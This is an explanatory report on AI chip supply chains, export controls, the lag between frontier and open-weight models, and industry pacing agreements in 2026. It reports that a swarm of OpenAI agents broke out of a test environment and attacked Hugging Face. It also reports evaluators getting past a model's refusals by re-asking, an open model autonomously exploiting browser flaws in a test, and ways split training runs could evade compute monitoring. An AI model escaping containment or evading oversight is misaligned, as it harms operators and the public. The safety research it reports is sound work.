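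A factory prints the chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines for commercial production. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and ASML has two Japanese competitors in that market, Nikon and Canon.

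The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking at about 90%. Its share of AI chips is higher, because those four designers supplied 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's figures. TSMC also had a record 72.5% of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%.

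AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data reaches the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The effective number of suppliers was about 2.6, up from 2.4 one quarter earlier, when SK hynix had 58%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports the investment bank Bernstein's estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion.

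Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The leading AI chips rely on a TSMC method called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest part. The packaging shortage eased, but everyone still depended on TSMC, so a step in the supply chain can remain a chokepoint for governance after it stops limiting production.

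Inspectors counting AI chips would do better to track memory and packaging than wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Most of the other wafers became chips for phones, personal computers and networks.

Finished chips mostly go to a few very large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

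### How few firms become few states

| Step | Leading companies | Effective number of companies | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | 2.1 | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | 1 | Netherlands |
| Advanced manufacture | TSMC | 1.2 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2.6 | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Close to 1 | Taiwan |
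| Ownership of chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | At most 9 | United States |

A government can require a licence for anything that companies export from its territory, so a supply-chain step with only one supplier usually gives one government a veto. The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC, which uses American machines and software, stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 after Washington extended that authority to Huawei's orders.

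In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It could not cut off the supply of machines alone, because Chinese factories could still buy ASML's best DUV machines from the Netherlands, and Japanese companies sold much of the equipment used alongside them. The Dutch government had blocked only exports of EUV machines to China, starting in 2019. In 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for advanced DUV machines. All three governments are key actors because any one of them could undo much of the effect of the others' controls by allowing sales. The licensing rules left out many older machines, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

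Dutch and Japanese rules cover chipmaking machines. American rules on finished chips have changed direction several times. In early 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for chip exports to most of the world, and a few months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Under a January 2026 rule, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials no longer presumed they would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and instead judged each application separately. Sellers had to show that American buyers had enough supply, and they had to have the chips tested in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that Chinese buyers had to check who would use the chips, including customers who rented them remotely.

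On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, except for American companies' own data centres there. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to new chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It also formally repealed the Biden rule. Over the previous 18 months or so, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

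Even when one state controls the supply, its agencies can disagree and companies can influence its decisions. Four American agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but the Commerce Department, which keeps the list, had not done so. Megaspeed says it follows all export laws. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule instead of Commerce. The January relaxation had followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Stigler would have expected a dominant company to have this kind of influence.

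China also has chokepoints. For example, it produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, that the suspension was due to end in late November, and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi did not settle the dispute at their Shenzhen meeting. The American government may therefore have to trade away some of its control over chips to get minerals.

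### Chinese chips without EUV machines

SMIC makes advanced chips with DUV machines by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. Each pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the last. If ten layers of a chip each need four passes instead of one, that adds 30 passes. If each extra pass ruins 1% of the chips, about a quarter of the output is lost. The method is expensive, but a government that cares more about independence than profit can pay for it. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022. In December 2025, the analysis company TechInsights found that SMIC had advanced somewhat further, but not as far as TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020.

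Evertiq reports that SMIC's revenue rose 20% in one quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion. This is weak evidence about AI chips because much of SMIC's business is in older chips.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should be faster because it knows the method works and employs people who have used it, just as the Soviet Union was faster with the atomic bomb. But even after making a few chips in a laboratory, the machine would need much more development before it could run day and night in a factory.

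Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' stated specifications, according to Epoch AI. The change is due more to a pause in official Nvidia sales than to Huawei's output, which was still 3% of the total in Voronoi's figures.

Memory may hold Huawei back as much as manufacturing does. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American controls blocked such sales. That is enough for 875,000 chips at eight stacks each. Buyers can soften a new control by stockpiling before it starts, but they need another source once the stock runs out. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design from 2026.

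### Smuggled, rented and home-designed chips

A study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, with a wide margin of error. The world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 100,000 chips were about 0.5% of it. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap between Chinese and American companies. But training one frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so smuggling on this scale could supply one hidden project of the kind a safety agreement would have to prevent. Smugglers would still have to get the chips into one place or make scattered ones work together.

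Renting advanced chips is easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese company that is barred from buying a chip can pay to use one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) explains that the November rule is meant to close this gap. In May, the US had already issued guidance warning that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to acquire advanced chips. However, BIS (2026), the bureau that runs the controls, let data centres keep using chips they already had.

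Renting chips to Chinese companies weakens an embargo, but it can make an AI safety agreement easier to monitor, because the chips stay in a large data centre whose owner knows who the customers are. If the new rule pushes Chinese companies from rented chips towards smuggled or Chinese ones, the United States will deny them some computing power but will no longer be able to monitor some of what they still have.

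Large companies that design their own AI chips have added to the number of actors only at the first step of the supply chain, chip design. Google's own chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Google buys them through Broadcom, an American chip company, which orders them from TSMC. Amazon's chips also come from TSMC. A rule that TSMC had to carry out would therefore cover these new designers as well as Nvidia.

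### Watching the factories

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for stopping AI development. He considers an arrangement in which governments move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. This arrangement requires governments to know where the chips are.

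Barnett argues that tracking new chips is much easier than finding chips already sold, because new chips come from a few factories that rely on a few suppliers. Sold chips may be in military sites or small companies' server rooms, and smuggled ones leave no paperwork. He therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. New chips could also carry a device that reports their location and stops them from working if someone disables it.

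Fast growth in the chip supply makes his proposal more useful. Designers supplied about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, when the total stock was about 20 million. If sales had stayed at that rate and governments had begun tracking every new chip at the start of 2026, tracked chips would have made up half of the world's computing power early in 2027. With growing sales, they would reach half sooner. The untracked half would still be a problem, and the problem would grow if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

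He sorts 15 changes by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; states refuse inspections; AI companies gain political influence |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; AI development spreads to more countries |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms cut the computing power needed; a developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

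This is Barnett's judgment rather than a measurement, and he says nobody knows how much spread would be too much. Still, it is a reason to protect the supply chain early. Governments can try again after failed talks, but they cannot easily take away another country's knowledge of how to build chips, and they failed to do so with centrifuges.

### Whether controls build up the rival

The main objection to export controls is that they give China a reason to build the supply chain the controls are meant to deny it. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which then has more money and experience to improve its chips. High prices similarly increased the supply of uranium. Huang has long opposed leaving the Chinese market to others, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it a disservice to the United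 States. His argument could be right even though Nvidia would have earned billions from those sales.

The H200 sales of 2026 partly tested whether American controls were the main reason for China's push for its own chips. If they were, Beijing should have welcomed the imports after Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Instead, it restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Their combined computing power is roughly half of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips without explaining why.

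Beijing's choice suggests that lifting the controls now would do little to slow Huawei. The controls may still have strengthened China's push for its own chips by convincing Beijing, over several years, that American supply was unreliable. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, so some of that push would have come anyway.

Huang and Barnett are also mostly talking about different goods. Selling China a finished chip takes a customer from Huawei, and Chinese factories learn little from it, whereas selling China an EUV machine would let those factories make better chips for years. A government could accept Huang's argument about chips and still keep strict controls on machines, though it would then have to monitor many more chips inside China.

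### How long each chokepoint may last

The following estimates are rough. They assume no war over Taiwan and no new way of making chips that does without the present factories.

| Step | How long a few companies are likely to keep control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | It is already loosening | Large buyers can design their own chips, and Beijing steers Chinese buyers to Huawei |
| Packaging | 1 to 3 years | Intel offers an alternative, and memory makers and designers want more capacity |
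| High-bandwidth memory | 3 to 5 years | The three makers are nearly sold out, but Chinese companies started years behind |
| Advanced manufacture | 4 to 7 years | New factories are slow to build, and SMIC lacks EUV machines |
| EUV machines | Until the early or middle 2030s | China's prototype still has to become a reliable product |
| Ownership of chips | At least 3 years, by share | The largest five owners' share has been rising |

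A new supplier would not always add another government to the key actors. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes Intel's packaging as a challenge to TSMC's, but Intel is American. If Samsung won advanced chip orders away from TSMC, Taiwan would lose its near-veto, but the United States could still regulate both companies through the American technology they use. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which puts part of its output under direct American authority. A complete Chinese supply chain would be the big change for governments, and the slowest parts to develop are probably EUV machines and memory.

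China can weaken the chokepoints without matching TSMC. If it can make a few hundred thousand adequate chips a year, at whatever cost, an agreement on AI development will need its consent. Huawei's output was already at about that level in late 2025. The concentrated supply chain can still give the United States and its allies a large lead over China and let them monitor most of the world's new chips. Monitoring the rest would require inspections inside Chinese factories, which only the Chinese government can allow.

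## How fast frontier AI capability spreads to other developers

A concentrated chip supply limits how many companies can train the largest AI models. It does less to limit how many can reach a given level of capability, because reaching that level takes less computing power each year. Rules that bind only today's leading developers may work for a few months or for many years, depending on how far behind other developers are and how fast they catch up.

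### Three leaders and at least six followers

The three companies at the frontier in late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were all American. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, close behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

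At least six more companies are within about eight months of the leaders on some measure. The table sorts all nine by country and by whether anyone can download their strongest model.

| Position | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, weights private | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | None |
| Just behind, weights private | Meta | Alibaba |
| Just behind, weights public | Amazon | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek |

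The evidence for Meta and Alibaba is older than the rest. In Epoch AI's data from May, Meta's April model scored about the same as an Anthropic model released two months earlier, and Alibaba's scored about the same as an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. A looser cutoff would add companies. Still, nine companies is within Belfield's range of 5 to 10, and two governments have authority over all nine.

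### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is how long after the leaders a follower reaches the same level of performance. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

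These lags grow by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag at release has no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

The method is also sensitive to small differences in score, because the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose the leaders release a model that scores 150 points in January and one that scores 160 in July. A follower that scores 150 in August counts as seven months behind, but one that scores 151 counts as one month behind. Averages over many models are more reliable. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

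Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by 4.4 months, which means the closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the networks. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

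The gap may have widened again. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry used different tests from AISI, so the two results do not establish that the gap widened.

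### Why the real lag may be longer

All these comparisons use released models, but the leading companies have better unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a chart Anthropic published in December includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had privately reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level two months before it released Fable 5.1, the real lag would be five months instead of three. Followers also finish models before they release them, which offsets some of this error.

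Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, so a follower may do better on those than on unfamiliar work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on expert knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

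Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Misuse also depends on how soon people can get a capability without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dangerous-biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

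### How followers catch up with fewer chips

Better methods reduce the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a large model to a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale and estimates that this number falls by a factor of about six each year. An earlier estimate by Ho and others was a factor of 2.8.

The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It also gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train the model in 100 days, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

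| Years from now | Operations at sixfold gains | Chips | Operations at 2.8-fold gains | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |

If computing efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months, compared with 27 months if it improves 2.8-fold a year. Small developers may not get the full benefit, because some methods help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that saves almost nothing in a small run but three-quarters of the computing power in a run 100,000 times larger.

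The starting point may also be lower than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Regulators have often used training compute to decide which models to oversee, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss these.

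The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and would still take 10²⁶ with late-2026 methods. If he is right, monitoring large clusters can still catch attempts to match the best models for a while, but it already misses many models that are slightly less capable.

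Better algorithms alone do not explain how quickly followers have caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. According to Epoch AI, Kimi took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. If better algorithms cut the computation needed sixfold each year, they would account for a factor of only 2.3 over that period. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true figure is half as large, something else must have helped Moonshot.

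Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, likely contributes to the spread of frontier capability. Anyone who can pay to use a leading developer's model can collect its answers, and training on them transfers some of what the leader learned from expensive research. A leader can make distillation harder by watching for customers who collect answers on a large scale, or by keeping its best model private.

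Followers also learn from published research and by working out what the leaders have done. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, pulls ahead, and loses its lead as others copy the method. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This measures how fast an advance spreads, but the leaders have usually released better models by the time followers match the first one.

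Leading companies have become more careful about what they reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This secrecy probably slows other developers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far ahead the leaders are.

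### Training in many places at once

New methods also let developers train one model on chips in different places. Normally, the chips exchange results constantly over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500, enough to make ordinary internet connections usable. One group trained a model of about 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on chips that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

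Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company connects its own data centres, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips with nobody in charge. Distributed training mostly helps large companies, because it lets them keep growing when no single site has enough electricity. Decentralised training could bring in new developers, but the models trained this way by 2025 performed worse than others of the same size.

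Neither method reduces the number of operations needed, and large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover. Training in many places therefore weakens monitoring more than it weakens the leaders' advantage. A developer could split one large run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job, and inspectors would have to combine the providers' records to detect the full run.

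### Whether the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as computing power *C* grows, but more and more slowly:

loss = 1,070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

In their example, two developers start with $1,000 each. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing power a dollar buys by about 3.9 every year. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the other also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year. Under the formula, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The bigger spender stays ahead, but both developers' losses approach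 the same floor of 1.7.

Gundlach and colleagues' real-world evidence is mixed. Models that are cheap to run had nearly caught up with the best ones on a common test, but the data on models with small training budgets was inconclusive. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, because it leaves out the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their argument would hold for this later stage of training.

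All three of them also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which limits the conclusion. The paper shows that the gap must close on any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may keep its lead forever or extend it.

The gap between a leading model and a follower can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose the follower gets 10% of its answers wrong and the leader 1%. Later the follower gets 1% wrong and the leader 0.01%. The gap in correct answers has shrunk from 9 percentage points to about 1, but the follower now makes 100 times as many mistakes as the leader, instead of 10 times. Someone who checks every answer will hardly notice the difference, but it will matter more than before to someone who wants a model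 to complete thousands of steps without a mistake.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, when performance has no ceiling the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. If performance grew with the logarithm of computing power, the richer developer in the $1,000 example would pull ahead by the same amount every year.

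On task length, followers have recently been gaining on the leaders. Mozilla estimates that the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is unlikely if much of their speed comes from copying, which gets harder as there is less left to copy. But Moonshot and Amazon can also increase their spending, unlike the fixed-budget developers in the theory.

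### A lasting lead without a lasting monopoly

Even if the leading developers always stay ahead, they will not be the only ones with a particular dangerous capability for long. If other developers are always six months behind, for example, their models will gain each capability six months after the leaders' models do. Whether performance has a ceiling matters less here, because a model only has to be good enough to do the harm.

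Epoch AI tested one such capability in late 2026. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it before users have updated. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 did this without human help against six recent versions of the Firefox browser, in an isolated test environment, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed against Chrome. Such attacks used to take an expert a long time or require special access to a frontier model.

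With a lag of three to seven months, a capability that first appears in a public closed model in January would be in a downloadable one between April and August. Until then, three companies under one government can limit who uses it. One defector can undo this kind of restraint, so a single downloadable release is enough to end their control. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of the leaders' advantage a "governance window". During this period, software makers can use the leaders' models to fix flaws in their software before attackers have models as good, but a few months is very little time for governments to negotiate a treaty.

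Followers can also hold back by keeping their weights private. Alibaba did this with Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, although its reason may have been commercial. AISI points out that a developer that controls access can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. But one company's restraint does little if others publish their weights. Three weeks after Alibaba's release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

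## Whether the few leading AI companies can agree to slow down

The autumn of 2026 was a fairly direct test of the claim that a small group can govern itself. The leading American AI companies are few, they answer to one government, and their leaders publicly said they wanted to slow down. By early December, the companies had accepted internal controls, and two had let in outside evaluators. The companies had not agreed on any limit to how fast they improve their models.

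### From a petition to an accord

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but it committed nobody to slowing down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. So did John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Laboratory groups often failed because each player doubted that the rest would cooperate, so a public list of signatories from rival companies could help even without a commitment.

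Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday, 12 September, and gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training models.

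According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details still needed work.

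Four companies reached a common position in nine hours, which fits Oye's argument that small groups find common interests more easily. But endorsing a general direction commits them to little, and none of the four specified a pace.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

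None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The accord also leaves out five of the nine companies at or just behind the frontier, namely Amazon and the four Chinese ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. OpenAI launched products the same day that were meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

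### What the companies bound themselves to

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Who checks | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Outside groups such as METR | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams, outside auditors and boards | No |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | Nobody yet | Undecided | Yes |
| Amodei's principles for a law | Anthropic has taken first steps | Undecided | Yes, in two of the five |

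Embedded evaluators are outsiders with offices, badges and company laptops, much like the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called Amodei's plan to admit them to Anthropic a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

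The evaluators have already contradicted a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

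Amodei went further in November, proposing five principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic says it has begun to follow the principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise those steps over time.

### Whether development slowed

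METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Using Anthropic's own capability index, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

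The estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If so, without that help Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

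OpenAI's figures also support this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed results that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The two results show how fast the companies were moving when they promised in September to slow down, but neither is a fair test of whether they kept that promise. METR finished less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and a company that decided in September to slow down would probably have been training its autumn models already.

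The autumn's releases show no slowdown either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November. 机器之心 reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic also had unreleased models from that month, so each kept building new models after its chief executive endorsed pacing. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast", and the companies might have gone even faster without the promises. But nobody can check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down if it sets no number and allows for record results.

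### A speed limit based on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that companies set such a number together, but he did not say what it should be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. He published OpenAI's figures, even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

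With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they would be. He also expected current ways of auditing models to get worse. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to "common limits" which they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

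Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at OpenAI's earlier rate, but takes about seven weeks at the 2026 rate. Companies that wait until they are close to a limit will have very little time to negotiate it.

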